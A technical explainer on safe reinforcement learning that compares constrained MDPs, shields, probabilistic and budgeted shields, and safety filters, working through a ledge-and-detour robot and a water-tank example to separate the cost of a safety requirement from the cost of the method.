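# Shielding, reward shaping and uncertainty-aware planning in safe reinforcement learning: what each guarantees and what it costs

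## What it means for a learning agent to be safe, optimal and sample-efficient

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, such as a board game, a power grid or a robot's surroundings. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. AlphaZero learned to play Go this way. In some environments errors can do damage, and safe reinforcement learning tries to limit that damage while still doing the task well.

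### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) writes it as a tuple (S, A, P, r, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′, and r(s, a) is the reward for taking that action in that state. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. When it is below 1, later rewards count for less than earlier ones, and at 1 they count the same. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

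A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick an action in each state. The rule may involve chance, for instance "go left with probability 0.4". The return is the total reward, often discounted, that the agent collects over an episode or a lifetime. The same policy can produce different returns on different runs, because both the environment and the policy can be random. Researchers therefore compare policies by their average return, which they call the expected return, or often just the return. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

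Many algorithms estimate the value of an action, or Q-value. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. An agent that had the best policy's Q-values could pick the action with the highest one in every state. Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989, estimates these values from experience. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it moves its estimate of Q(s, a) a small fraction of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next action with the highest estimate.

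Q-learning is model-free because it never estimates the transition probabilities P. Model-based algorithms typically estimate the transition probabilities and rewards from data, then compute a policy as if the estimates were accurate (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*). This assumption matters for safety because an estimate based on little data can be badly wrong about a rare accident.

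### A ledge and a detour

In a simple example, a robot has to reach a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives +20, and there is no discounting. One route runs along a ledge and takes 4 steps, but on the last step the robot has a 5% chance of missing the goal and falling into a pit, which ends the episode. The other route is a 10-step detour with no risk of falling.

The ledge has an expected return of 0.95 × 20 − 4 = 15, while the detour returns 20 − 10 = 10. An agent that maximises only expected return takes the ledge every time and falls on one trip in twenty. This behaviour is optimal under the reward function, because the only penalty for a fall is losing the reward of 20.

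### Harm during training and harm after it

The agent has none of these numbers at the start. It has to explore, by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and exploit, by using the best actions it has found so far. A common compromise is to take a random action occasionally, say one time in ten, and the best-looking action the rest of the time.

Exploration does harm because the agent has no data about the pit until it first falls in. With a 5% chance of falling each time, an agent that walks the ledge twenty times has a 36% chance (0.95 to the power of 20) of never falling, and would then have no evidence that the route is risky. An agent that walks it a thousand times will have a fairly precise estimate of the risk, but will have fallen about fifty times.

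Random exploration can do damage even when the policy it leads to is harmless. On a grid where the shortest path runs right beside a cliff, for example, Q-learning finds that path. If every move goes where the agent directs it, an agent that follows the path exactly never falls. But while it still chooses one move in ten at random, some of those moves take it over the edge.

Safety during training and safety after it are separate properties, and standard reinforcement learning guarantees neither (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*). Penalising unsafe actions during learning does not guarantee safety either, because an agent may still choose one after it has stopped exploring (Könighofer and colleagues, 2025, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*). In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi,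 Shen and Sui (2024) sort safe reinforcement learning algorithms by whether they guarantee safety only after learning has converged or during training as well. They list neither guarantee for constrained policy optimisation (CPO), one of the best-known algorithms in the field.

How much safety during training matters depends on where the agent trains. In a simulator, a fall does no damage and only uses computing time. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) noted that researchers typically trained agents mostly or entirely in simulation, but they expected a shift towards training in the real world because some things, such as how people behave around a robot, are hard to simulate. An agent can also learn offline from a fixed log of past data. It does no harm while it learns this way, but the log may not cover the situations the new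 policy leads to.

### Three safety requirements

Nobody can say what safety costs before saying what it is. The designer first declares certain states unsafe, and one entry into such a state counts as a violation. Most of the literature then asks for one of the following:

- Zero violations: at every time step, the probability that the agent is in an unsafe state is 0.
- A bounded probability of violation: the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state at least once between the first step and the last is at most δ. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy that meets this requirement (1 − δ)-safe.
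- A bounded expected cost: every state and action carries a cost c(s, a), for example 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, and the expected sum of these costs over an episode, discounted or not, is at most a budget d.

An MDP with such a cost function and budget is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those that stay within the budget.

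A policy can satisfy a CMDP and still break both of the other requirements. Suppose a delivery robot should keep off a cycle path, each time step on the path costs 1, and the budget is 1 per trip. A robot that cuts across the path for one time step on every trip stays within budget, even though every trip includes a violation. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain point out that a CMDP allows violations in all trajectories as long as their amount stays under the threshold. They consider this unsuitable for tasks like driving, where even one collision is unacceptable.

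A small budget also limits the probability of any violation. Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of entering an unsafe state at least once is no larger than the expected number of time steps spent in unsafe states, because every run that enters an unsafe state adds at least 1 to the count. An undiscounted budget of 0.02 unsafe steps per episode therefore keeps the probability of a violation at or below 2%, and with a budget of zero the three requirements coincide. The reverse does not hold, since a policy that very rarely enters the unsafe region but stays there for a long time can meet the probability bound and still exceed the budget.

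Mestres and colleagues argue that many requirements in robotics, such as a cap on the chance of a collision, are more naturally stated as probabilities. The CMDP is still popular because its cost adds up over time the same way reward does, so algorithms built to estimate and improve returns need little change to work with it.

A fall from the ledge ends the episode, so each episode contains at most one fall, and the expected number of falls equals the probability of falling. A fall budget of 2% therefore means the same thing under either reading. An agent that takes the ledge with probability p falls with probability 0.05p, so it stays within the budget up to p = 0.4. The best policy within the budget takes the ledge on 40% of trips and the detour on 60%, and its average return is 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 10 = 12.

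The best policy here tosses a coin, and the need for randomness is a known feature of CMDPs. Kushwaha and colleagues cite Eitan Altman's 1999 result that a finite CMDP always has an optimal policy that does not change over time, but that this policy may have to be random. Without the coin toss, the robot must either always take the ledge, which leads to too many falls, or always take the detour, which has a return of 10. The requirement limits only the average risk over all trips to 2%, so the robot still faces a 5% risk on each trip by the ledge.

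Each of the three requirements can apply to the final policy alone or, more strictly, to every policy the agent uses during training. Even if every policy during training respects the 2% budget, ten thousand training trips can include about two hundred falls. Mestres and colleagues prove a guarantee of this stricter kind for their algorithm. Under smoothness assumptions, if the first policy meets the constraint, no later one exceeds it by more than a margin that shrinks as the agent collects more runs per update and as its estimates become less biased. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − Kp after K updates, where p is the chance of failure allowed per update, so it weakens as training goes on. They applied the algorithm to a humanoid robot and a small drone, and acknowledge that the practical version does not meet all of the theorem's assumptions.

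### What the requirement costs and what the method adds

A safety requirement rules out some policies, which may include the optimal one. The resulting loss in return is the best return of any policy minus the best return of any policy that meets the requirement. This loss depends only on the task and the requirement, so no algorithm that meets the requirement can avoid it.

| Requirement | Best policy | Chance of a fall | Return | Cost of the requirement |
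|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always the ledge | 5% | 15 | 0 |
| Fall on at most 2% of trips | Ledge on 40%, detour on 60% | 2% | 12 | 3 |
| Never fall | Always the detour | 0% | 10 | 5 |

The cost of the method is the best return any safe policy can achieve minus the return the method reaches. A better algorithm can lower this cost.

Experimenters often compare a safe agent's return with an unconstrained agent's, but these returns alone don't show how much of the gap is due to the safety requirement and how much to the method. For example, a safe agent might take the detour and get a return of 10, while the unconstrained agent gets 15. If the requirement was "never fall", it accounts for the whole gap of 5, and the method lost nothing. If the requirement was the 2% budget, it accounts for only 3, and the method lost the other 2.

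The comparison can also mislead in the other direction, by making a safety constraint seem to raise the best achievable reward. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver a package past buildings, with a 5% chance that the wind would push it off course. They used a shield, a component that blocks actions it classifies as unsafe, and varied the risk it tolerated. With no tolerated risk, the drone flew around the building and ended with a lower reward, much like the robot on the detour. With a tolerated risk of 3% or 5%, it flew between the buildings, learned faster and got a higher reward than the drone without a shield. However, the best unconstrained policy is never worse than the best constrained one, because an unconstrained agent can use the same policy. The unshielded drone had probably not reached its own optimum when training stopped. If so, the comparison also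 measured how well the baseline had learned.

The way a method states the problem can lower its return before any learning starts. Suppose the designer wants at most a 2% chance of a fall but uses an algorithm that can only handle expected costs, and so sets a budget of 0.02 unsafe time steps. Suppose also that after a fall the robot lies in the pit for five time steps, without further reward, before the episode ends. Each walk along the ledge now has an expected cost of 0.25, so the budget allows the ledge on only 8% of trips. The return drops from 12 to 10.4, and the method is responsible for that loss of 1.6. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain prove that this kind of loss is at most δ multiplied by a factor that is larger where the constraint is harder to satisfy. The loss disappears at δ = 0.

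### Sample efficiency

Sample efficiency describes how few interactions with the environment an agent needs to reach a given return. It is separate from how high the agent's final return is. For example, one algorithm may settle on the detour after fifty trips, while another may need five thousand to find the 40/60 mixture.

Chen, Chi and colleagues describe two ways that theorists measure sample efficiency. Sample complexity is the smallest number of samples that guarantees, with high probability, an error below a chosen threshold. Regret is the reward that an optimal policy would have collected over the whole learning period minus the reward that the learner collected. Unlike sample complexity, regret therefore accounts for poor performance during training.

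Model-based algorithms tend to need fewer samples because they can reuse each one through the model, though the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that this depends on the model making good predictions. For problems small enough to list every state in a table, Chen, Chi and colleagues report that model-based algorithms reach the theoretical optimum even when data are very scarce. Standard versions of Q-learning fall short of that optimum in some settings. However, model-based algorithms need more memory and computation, and it is still unknown whether a model-free algorithm could match the optimum in every setting while keeping its lower memory use.

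Shielding, reward shaping and uncertainty-aware planning are three families of techniques for making an agent safe, and they intervene at different points. A shield checks each action the agent is about to take against a model of the environment, and blocks or replaces the action if it is unsafe. Reward shaping changes the reward, most simply by adding a penalty for unsafe states, so that the agent learns to avoid them. In uncertainty-aware planning, the agent predicts the results of its options with a learned model and avoids those that could turn out badly if the model is wrong.

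## How a shield decides which actions to block

A shield needs a rule defining what must never happen and a model of what the environment can do after each action. A program uses these to work out which actions, in each state, still leave the agent a way to stay safe. This calculation does not use the reward, so a designer can build the shield without knowing how best to do the task.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields into reinforcement learning from formal methods, the field that uses mathematical proof to check that programs and machines meet their specifications. In this paper, a shield must prevent every violation, during training and afterwards, and must block an action only if that action could endanger safety.

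### Before or after the agent's choice

In pre-shielding, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions at every step, and the agent picks one. In post-shielding, the agent picks from all its actions, and the shield replaces the choice if it is unsafe.

Pre-shielding needs a learning algorithm that can handle a changing list of actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that several common algorithms have "masked" versions, which take the forbidden actions as an extra input. A post-shield only intercepts the agent's output, so it is easier to add and also works on an already trained policy.

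A post-shield must choose a replacement for each action it blocks. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes several methods from the literature. The shield can pick a safe action at random, hand over to a fail-safe controller, or take the safe action closest to the agent's choice (projection). Projection suits continuous actions such as steering angles, but there may be no sensible distance between discrete actions such as "open the valve" and "close the valve". Alshiekh and colleagues have the agent rank actions, and the shield executes the first safe one.

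Replacement also complicates learning, because the agent receives the reward for an action it didn't choose. Suppose the robot from the ledge example tries to turn towards the pit and the shield sends it straight on. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways for the agent to learn from this. It can record a punishment for turning, and so learn to avoid the turn without ever falling. Or it can record the reward from going straight on as the reward for turning, in which case turning may look as good as going straight, because the shield always converts one into the other. Either way, the final policy may still contain unsafe choices, so the shield has to stay on after training.

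### From a safety rule to a game

To build a shield, the designer first writes the rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The logic combines "and", "or" and "not" with operators such as G ("always") and X ("at the next step"), so G(level < 100) means that the level is below 100 at every step. The rule has to be a safety specification, meaning that every violation shows up after finitely many steps and nothing later can undo it. This includes "the drone never collides" but excludes "the drone eventually arrives", because a drone that has not yet arrived may still do so.

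A standard algorithm then turns the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads events one at a time. Its state records the part of the past that the rule depends on, such as how long ago a valve last moved. If an event breaks the rule, the automaton enters an error state.

The designer also supplies an abstraction of the environment, which is a coarse, finite model that lists what can happen after each action but gives no probabilities. The model must be conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real environment can do and possibly more. It can be finite even if the real environment has infinitely many states or nobody knows its exact behaviour.

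The next step combines the automaton and the abstraction into a two-player game. Each state of the game pairs one state of the automaton with one state of the abstraction. One player, the environment, picks the next observation, and the other, the agent, picks the next action. The agent loses if the automaton ever reaches its error state. Treating the environment as an opponent prepares the shield for the most damaging events the abstraction allows. If the real environment does something the abstraction rules out, the game counts as a win for the agent, because the shield only has to work in environments that match the abstraction.

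An algorithm solves this game by working backwards from the set of unsafe states. It adds every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment can respond in a way that leads into the set. It repeats this step with the enlarged set until there are no more states to add. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls the added states dangerous. No violation has occurred in them yet, but the agent can no longer rule one out by its own choices. The remaining states form the winning region. The computation takes time proportional to the size of the game.

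The shield then permits any action that is certain to keep the game inside the winning region and blocks all others.

### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to save energy. The heater's energy use depends on the water level, and the agent has to learn how. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litres per second flow out at all times. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

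The game for this tank has 602 states. This is consistent with 100 water levels times six valve conditions (open or closed for one, two, or at least three seconds), plus a single state for all failures and another for all departures from the abstraction.

The finished shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93, although the tank still has room for several litres. The backward computation shows why:

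1. If the valve has to stay open for one more second, a level of 98 is already dangerous, because 2 litres may flow in and none may flow out.
2. With two seconds to go, 96 is dangerous for the same reason.
3. With three seconds to go, which is the situation just after the agent decides to open the valve, 94 is dangerous.

From 93, the level rises to 99 in the worst case, and the agent can then close the valve. A shield that reacted only when the tank was almost full would be too late, because the three-second rule would by then prevent the agent from closing the valve.

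The lower limit works the same way. The shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4, because a closed valve has to stay closed for three seconds and the tank can lose 3 litres in that time. The decision also depends on how long the valve has been open or closed. At level 95, a valve that has been open for three seconds may stay open because the agent can close it a second later, but a closed valve may not open because it would then have to stay open for three seconds.

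The shield blocks opening the valve when the level is 95, even if someone is drawing a bath at that moment and the level would have stayed the same, because under the abstraction the outflow might stop.

### Why it works, and in what sense it interferes as little as possible

The correctness proof is by induction. The game starts in the winning region. From every state in the region, and for every observation the environment can produce, at least one action keeps the game inside, because otherwise the backward computation would have removed the state. The shield permits only such actions, so the game never leaves the region, which contains no unsafe states. The same argument shows that the agent always has at least one permitted action.

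Alshiekh and colleagues prove minimal interference by constructing, for any action the shield blocks, an environment in which blocking it was necessary. In this environment, every event the abstraction allows has positive probability. Because the action leads out of the winning region, some sequence of events allowed by the abstraction ends in a violation whatever the agent does next. This sequence is finite, so it also has positive probability. The constructed environment is consistent with everything observed so far, so those observations could not have ruled it out. Any shield that guarantees safety in all environments matching the abstraction must therefore block the same action.

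The shield is minimal only for a given abstraction and a requirement of zero violations. A coarser abstraction leads to a shield that blocks more actions.

Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, rely on the related fact that if a safety rule can be enforced, there is exactly one most permissive way to enforce it. This is because two safe lists of permitted actions can be merged into a longer list that is still safe, since every action on it leads to a state from which one of the original lists can be followed. Rules such as "the drone eventually arrives" have no most permissive shield, because however many detours one shield allows before forcing the drone to its destination, another could allow one more. Even with the most permissive list for a safety rule, a post-shield must still choose which permitted action to use as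 a replacement. Corsi and colleagues pick the one nearest to the original action, and call the best choice an open problem.

### Shields that tolerate some risk

A shield of this kind would never let the robot onto the ledge, because the game rules out any possible fall, whether its probability is 5% or one in a billion. If every route carried some tiny risk, the winning region would be empty and there would be no shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) therefore keeps the probabilities in the model and has the shield compare risks.

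The calculation usually looks ahead a fixed number of steps, h. Over an unlimited time, even a very rare accident that can happen at any step will almost certainly happen eventually, so a limit on lifetime risk would often be nearly as strict as a ban. Let m(s, h) be the lowest probability, over all ways of acting, of reaching an unsafe state within h steps from state s. It follows from three rules:

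- If s is unsafe, m(s, h) = 1.
- If s is safe and no steps remain, m(s, 0) = 0.
- Otherwise, m(s, h) is the smallest value, over all actions a, of the sum Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′, h − 1) over the possible next states s′.

The sum in the last rule is the risk of action a, which is the chance of a violation if the agent takes a now and then acts as safely as possible for the remaining steps. The shield permits a if this risk is at most a threshold ε. The computation starts at h = 0 and works upwards, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

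Suppose the robot cannot turn round on the ledge. With one step left on the ledge, the risk of falling is 5%. Each earlier state on the ledge leads to the next with certainty, so stepping onto the ledge also has a risk of 5% when h is 4. A shield with ε = 2% blocks that step and a shield with ε = 5% permits it. But with h = 3, the calculated risk of the first step is zero, because the fall can only happen on the fourth. Both shields would let the robot onto the ledge, and the calculated risk would rise to 5% only when it was too late to turn back. The horizon therefore has to be at least as long as the time between a decision and its worst consequence.

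A fixed threshold can also leave the agent with no permitted action, if it happens to reach a state where every action's risk is above the threshold. The designer then needs a fallback. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) permits every action whose risk is within a small margin of the safest action's risk.

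Jansen and colleagues avoid the problem with a relative threshold. They choose δ between 0 and 1 and permit an action if δ times its risk is no more than the risk of the safest action. At δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and at δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. The shield always permits the safest action, so the agent is never stuck. However, if δ = 0.5 and the safest action carries a 40% risk, the shield also permits an action with an 80% risk. If the safest action carries no risk, like the detour, then for any δ above 0 the shield blocks every other action that carries even a tiny risk.

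### How small risks add up

Suppose the robot meets two ledges in a row, each with a 5% risk and a safe detour, and the designer sets ε = 5%. At the first ledge, the shield calculates the risk on the assumption that the robot will act as safely as possible afterwards and take the second detour. The result is 5%, so the shield permits the crossing. If the robot gets across, the shield permits the second crossing by the same calculation. A robot that never takes a detour therefore falls with probability 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. With fourteen such ledges, the probability is above one half.

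So a threshold on each decision does not limit the total risk. The calculation is correct at every step, but it assumes that the agent will act cautiously afterwards, which the shield never enforces. Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that their shield ignores the risk an agent has already taken, which they accept to keep the computation manageable.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes three ways to design a shield for such cases. The table applies them to the two ledges, with total risk limited to 5%.

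| What the shield permits | First ledge | Second ledge | Highest total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any action after which the limit could still be met from the present state | Permitted | Permitted | 9.75% |
| A risky action only if earlier risks leave room for it | Permitted | Permitted only after a detour around the first | 5% |
| No risky action of this kind | Blocked | Blocked | 0% |

The article favours the design in the top row because it carries over the idea behind the winning region, and it acknowledges that a shielded agent can break the specification as a result. It objects to keeping track of earlier risks because such shields are hard to compute and tend to be conservative, since they still count a risk after the agent has come through it safely. But a limit on the risk of the whole trip requires them to do so. If the designer has promised that at most one trip in twenty ends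 in a fall, one ledge uses up the allowance, even on trips where the robot crosses it safely. The shield therefore has to treat a robot that has crossed the first ledge differently from one that came by the detour, although both are now on firm ground. Blocking both ledges also keeps the promise, but in other environments this design can block every action even though safe policies exist.

### Shields with a risk budget

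The simplest way to limit the total risk is to divide the allowed risk among the time steps in advance. *RECREG* (2026) proves that if the risk budgets of the individual steps add up to at most ε, the shielded agent stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε. The proof assumes that a separate safe policy would meet the limit from every starting state. It uses the union bound, which says that the probability of at least one accident is never more than the sum of the probabilities of each. For example, budgets of 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625% and so on never exceed 5% in total. A fixed schedule may not match the task, however. A ledge with a 5% risk requires the whole budget when the robot reaches it.

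Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent decide where to spend its budget. They attach a number to each state, the safety level, which is the highest probability of a future violation that the agent is still allowed. It starts at the overall limit p. With each choice, the agent also sets the safety level for every state that might come next, subject to two conditions:

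- The average of the next levels, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must not exceed the present level.
- No state may get a level below the lowest risk that is achievable from it. An unsafe state therefore always has level 1.

In the two-ledge example with p = 8%, the robot falls from the first ledge with probability 5%, and the pit has level 1. The level q on the far side must therefore satisfy 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × q ≤ 0.08, so q is at most about 3.2%. Always taking the second ledge would require a level of 5%, but the robot may choose at random, and it reaches the limit on q exactly by taking that ledge with a probability of about 63%. With p = 5%, q would be 0 and the robot would have to take the second detour.

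The paper's first theorem states that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most p for any policy that follows these rules and chooses actions based only on the present state and level. This is because the level starts at p and its average can never rise. If more than a fraction p of runs ended in an unsafe state, where the level is 1, the average would be above p. The guarantee applies over an unlimited time horizon, both during and after training.

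The second theorem shows that if the shield uses the exact lowest risk for every state, the best policy under the shield has the highest return of any policy that respects the limit. For the single ledge and the 2% limit from the previous section, the robot can still learn to take the ledge on 40% of trips. A shield with a 2% threshold on each action would block the ledge completely. In practice the program computes upper estimates of the lowest risks, because an estimate that was too low could break the guarantee. As these estimates improve, the achievable return approaches the best one, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below p.

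Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' method still requires knowing how the safety-relevant part of the environment behaves, including its probabilities. The agent also has to manage a budget as well as choose actions. This makes the learning problem larger, and they warn that it may slow learning.

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a related method that needs no model and sets a budget for expected discounted cost, as in a CMDP. The agent learns a cost critic, a neural network that estimates the lowest future cost achievable after each action. At every step the agent proposes a probability for each action, together with a share of the budget. If the proposal would exceed the budget on average, the shield shifts just enough probability to the action the critic rates safest. Suppose the budget is 0.02, each fall costs 1, there is no discounting, and the robot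 wants to take the ledge for certain. The ledge has an expected cost of 0.05 and the detour costs nothing, so the shield shifts 60% of the probability to the detour, which again gives the 40/60 mixture.

The guarantee is weaker here because the critic can be wrong. If Δ is its largest error over all states and actions, and γ is the discount factor for costs, the expected cost can exceed the starting budget by up to 2Δ / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of only 0.01 allows an excess of 2, compared with budgets of 5 and 10 in the experiments. The bound holds throughout training, but Δ may be too large for it to be useful early on, when the critic has seen little data. The proof that the shield preserves the best return covers only deterministic environments, where each action has a single possible result.

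In experiments on six simulated robot tasks, PROSH did better than this bound suggests. It stayed within the cost budget from the start in two running tasks with a speed limit, and after a few steps in two tasks that involved driving in circles. In the two navigation tasks, its average cost stayed below the budget, but the variation between runs was large enough to take the cost over it.

### Safety filters for continuous states

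A program can check all 602 states of the tank game, but it can't check every state of a car individually, because speed and position can take infinitely many values. For these cases, control engineers use a safety filter, which does the same job as a post-shield but usually works with equations of motion instead of a table of states. Some researchers use the word "shield" for both. Three kinds of filter are common.

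A control barrier function assigns each state a number h(s), which is zero or more inside a chosen safe set and negative outside it. For a car approaching a wall, h could be the distance to the wall minus the distance the car needs to stop. In discrete time, a filter using this function permits an action only if the next state satisfies h(s′) ≥ (1 − α) h(s), where α is a constant between 0 and 1, so h can shrink towards zero but cannot drop below it. The filter typically executes the permitted action closest to the one the learner chose. The difficult part is finding a function for which a permitted action always exists.

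A predictive filter checks a plan at every step. The plan starts with the learner's action and continues with backup actions, such as braking. The filter computes all the states the system could reach during the plan. According to Krasowski and colleagues, all of these states have to be safe, and the plan has to end either with the episode or in a set of states known to be safe, such as standing still. If the check fails, the system can continue with the backup plan that passed one step earlier. The safe end state solves the problem that the three-step horizon caused on the ledge, because the filter never accepts a plan that only postpones the danger.

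Reachability analysis computes the maximal safe set, the continuous counterpart of the winning region, before the system starts. The filter only has to check that an action keeps the system inside this set, whatever the disturbances. Computing the set exactly is often impossible, so programs approximate it. Corsi and colleagues divide the state space into a grid and solve a game on the cells, treating a cell as unsafe if any part of it is. The resulting shield is safe, but it blocks some harmless actions near the boundaries. With a finer grid, the shield blocks fewer harmless actions but takes longer to compute.

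### What the guarantee rests on

Every proof in this section is about a model, so if the model wrongly treats a state as harmless, the shield will let the agent enter it. In the game of Alshiekh and colleagues, any event outside the abstraction counts as a win for the agent, and the shield guarantees nothing from then on. If the water main delivered 3 litres per second, for example, opening the valve at 93 could overflow the tank. A shield also depends on its inputs. Stopping a drone from entering cells marked as buildings does not ensure that the drone's camera recognises every building.

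A designer can guard against errors by making the model more pessimistic, for instance by assuming an inflow of up to 3 litres. The shield would then block opening the valve above level 90. A more pessimistic model keeps the system safe in more environments but blocks more actions, and with enough pessimism no action is left. Krasowski and colleagues report that engineers often weaken the safety requirement for this reason. For example, a self-driving car cannot rule out being hit by another driver, so engineers may require only that it never cause a collision. When nobody knows the probabilities in advance, researchers such as Brorholt and colleagues estimate them during training, so the shield is only as reliable as the estimates.

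The other limit is computation. The time needed grows in proportion to the number of states, but each new feature of the environment multiplies that number. Adding ten lamps that can each be on or off multiplies it by 1,024. Designers therefore leave out whatever doesn't affect safety. Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects items in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Which items remain affects the score but not collisions, and by ignoring such details they shrank their models by a factor of at least ten billion. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used the same idea for their own version of Pac-Man and still had more than 100,000 states to check. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* says that the best current methods can handle billions of states, but that real applications may need far more.

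Another way to save time is to check only the states that the agent is about to reach. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, did this for a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A snake can only choose a direction at corners and crossings, so the program computed the risks of the next choice while the snake moved along each corridor. Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. In a similar setting that they cite, computing a complete shield in advance took about six hours for 10 steps ahead. But the online shield's computing time grew exponentially with the number of steps. At 20 steps the slowest computations took about three seconds, and close to 30 steps they took minutes, which may be acceptable for a factory robot with slow tasks but not for a fast game.

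## Does a shield lower the best return an agent can reach?

A shield that keeps the robot off the ledge lowers its return by 5, but the requirement never to fall would lower it by 5 even without the shield, so the shield adds nothing to the loss. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that the same holds for any ideal safety filter. They call it a common misconception that filtering reduces the performance an agent can reach. How far their result applies to a real filter depends on how close that filter is to ideal.

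### The theorem

The setting is an MDP with a set of failure states that the agent must never enter. An action is safe if every state it can lead to lies in the maximal safe set. A perfect filter is a rule φ that takes the current state s and the agent's proposed action a, and outputs the action φ(s, a) that the agent will actually execute. For every state in the maximal safe set, it has to meet two conditions:

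- φ(s, a) is a safe action, whatever the agent proposes.
- If a is already safe, then φ(s, a) = a.

In the filtered decision process, this filter is part of the environment. The agent may propose any action, but the reward and the next state result from φ(s, a). If a robot proposes to take the ledge, for example, the filter sends it on the detour and it receives the detour's rewards.

The theorem has three parts:

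1. **Safety.** The agent never leaves the maximal safe set during training, whatever learning algorithm it uses.
2. **Convergence.** An algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs with discounting and bounded rewards also converges on the filtered process.
3. **Optimality.** Suppose a policy's return in the filtered process is within ε of the best possible there. If the agent runs this policy through the same filter in the real environment, it is safe, and its return is within ε of the best safe policy's.

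The first part follows directly from the definition of the filter. The second holds because the filtered process is itself an ordinary MDP. For the third, Oh and colleagues compare two equations for V(s), the best return achievable from state s:

- In the filtered process, V(s) is the maximum over all actions a of r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)], where s′ is the state that follows φ(s, a).
- In the original process with only safe actions allowed, V(s) is the maximum over safe actions a of r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)], where s′ is the state that follows a.

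The filter outputs only safe actions, and it can output all of them because it returns any safe proposal unchanged. Both maxima are therefore over the same actions. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, an equation of this kind has exactly one solution, so the best returns are equal. At the fork before the ledge, both of the filtered robot's proposals lead to the detour, which is the only option for the robot restricted to safe actions. The best return is 10 for both robots.

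### The best safe policy and the best policy of all

The theorem compares the filtered agent with the best safe policy, so the robot can match that policy and still lose the 5 points by avoiding the ledge. The theorem also describes only the limit of training and does not bound how many steps the agent needs to get close to that limit.

Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, uses the unconstrained optimum as the standard instead. If a supervisor always blocks an action in a given state, the agent never learns what that action is worth there and may miss the best policy. Some rules avoid this problem because they depend on how the agent reached the state. Under the rule "never move right twice in a row", an agent on a grid can still try moving right from a square if it arrived there by another move. For known, deterministic environments,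 Chen gives an exact condition for when the agent can still learn the unconstrained optimum. But the optimal policy may break the rule, so this result mainly helps when the rule applies only during training.

### Finding the maximal safe set

A perfect filter requires the maximal safe set. Oh and colleagues note that the exact numerical method for computing it does not scale beyond six continuous state dimensions, while the observations in their own experiments have 40 or more.

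Many filters therefore use a smaller set. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) defines a recoverable set, which contains the states from which a chosen backup policy can bring the system into a known safe region within a fixed time without an accident. If the backup policy only brakes, the set excludes states in which a car is too close to an obstacle to stop but could still swerve around it.

The optimality argument also works for a smaller set, as long as the filter can always keep the agent inside it, but it then shows only that the agent can reach the best return among policies that stay within that set. For example, if a coarse map marks part of the detour as too close to the pit, so that the robot has to walk 14 steps instead of 10, its return is at most 6. Further training cannot recover the missing 4.

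One response is to improve the backup policy. *RECREG* trains one policy for the task and another only for safety, and proves that the optimal safety policy has the largest possible safe set for every level of tolerated risk. But until training reaches that optimum, the filter must use an estimate of the set, which can be wrong.

### Blocking no more than necessary

When no violations are allowed, a shield can guarantee safety and still permit every safe policy. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that doing both can be impossible when the designer tolerates some risk. For every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, the paper constructs a five-state environment in which no shield achieves both.

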